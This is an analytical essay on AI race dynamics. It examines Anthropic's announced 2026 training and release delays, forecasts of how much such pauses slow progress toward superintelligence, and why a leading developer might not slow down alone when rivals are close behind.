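The leader might also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce several delays. They affect different stages of a model's life cycle, though some news coverage treated them as one.

Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which Amodei explained the delay. He wrote that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

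Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

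Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of future models. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit. He wants a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic is also moving staff from model development to safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely, and that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may slow Anthropic beyond the six weeks.

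Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expect six weeks to matter much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to forecast further ahead.

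| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
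| 60-day wait before research use | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The first figure is a median, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It is small because only the training run stops. Anthropic's researchers and agents can spend the six weeks running other experiments and improving their methods, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

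The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the company applies them to every new generation of models on the way to superintelligence, so the delays accumulate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate and assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough for AI to reach dangerous levels. Six waits would total 84 days if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

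These results depend on one group's model of how AI speeds up research, and that model may be wrong. But they suggest that the waiting period, which got less attention than the training delay, could set Anthropic back more. If Anthropic waited 14 days each time and its rivals didn't, it would lose about 37 days in total. That is more than a third of a three-month lead and all of a one-month lead. The training delay would barely slow Anthropic, so that delay is weak evidence that a leader would give up first place for safety.

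### Slowing down with rivals close behind

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. So far, 1,386 of them have signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who would both do better by cooperating but each have a reason not to.

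A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why a cautious company might keep going. Suppose its leaders think superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if they build it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. Suppose also that slowing down would raise the 80% to 90% but make them less likely to be first. The chances of being first in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of being first | Overall chance that it goes well |
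|---|---|---|
| Rivals close, full speed | 60% | 72% |
| Rivals close, slows down | 40% | 72% |
| Rivals far behind, full speed | 95% | 79% |
| Rivals far behind, slows down | 90% | 87% |

Slowing down is clearly worthwhile for a company with a comfortable lead, but it gains nothing when rivals are close behind, because the extra safety only makes up for the greater chance that a less careful company wins. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about countries in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he says that only a healthy lead would give democracies a margin for error. A company that trusted its rivals to be as careful as itself would also benefit from slowing down, since it would lose little if one of them got there first. But Anthropic's leaders founded it because they thought they could build AI more safely than others, so they are unlikely to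 have that trust.

Amodei's position fits this reasoning. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and asks for rules that would slow every company at once. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leader can also get its rivals to copy its safety practices.

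Companies have slowed down alone, but only briefly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, and it cut back research on Astra-class models in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. Some readers also doubt Anthropic's training delay. One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

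Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Shareholders have little reason to sell over a delay that loses a few days of progress, so we can't infer from the rise how they would react to one that lost Anthropic its lead.

A leader could slow down more safely relative to China, where developers are about half a year behind and depend partly on copying American models. If American companies had to hold each new model for 60 days and Chinese ones did not, Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the Chinese developers would have less to copy.

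The leader might also misjudge how close its rivals are. In the late 1950s many American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and pushed for a rapid build-up. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), an intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about forty. AI developers know even less about one another's unreleased models, and a company that wrongly believes a rival is just behind it has as much reason to rush as if the belief were true.
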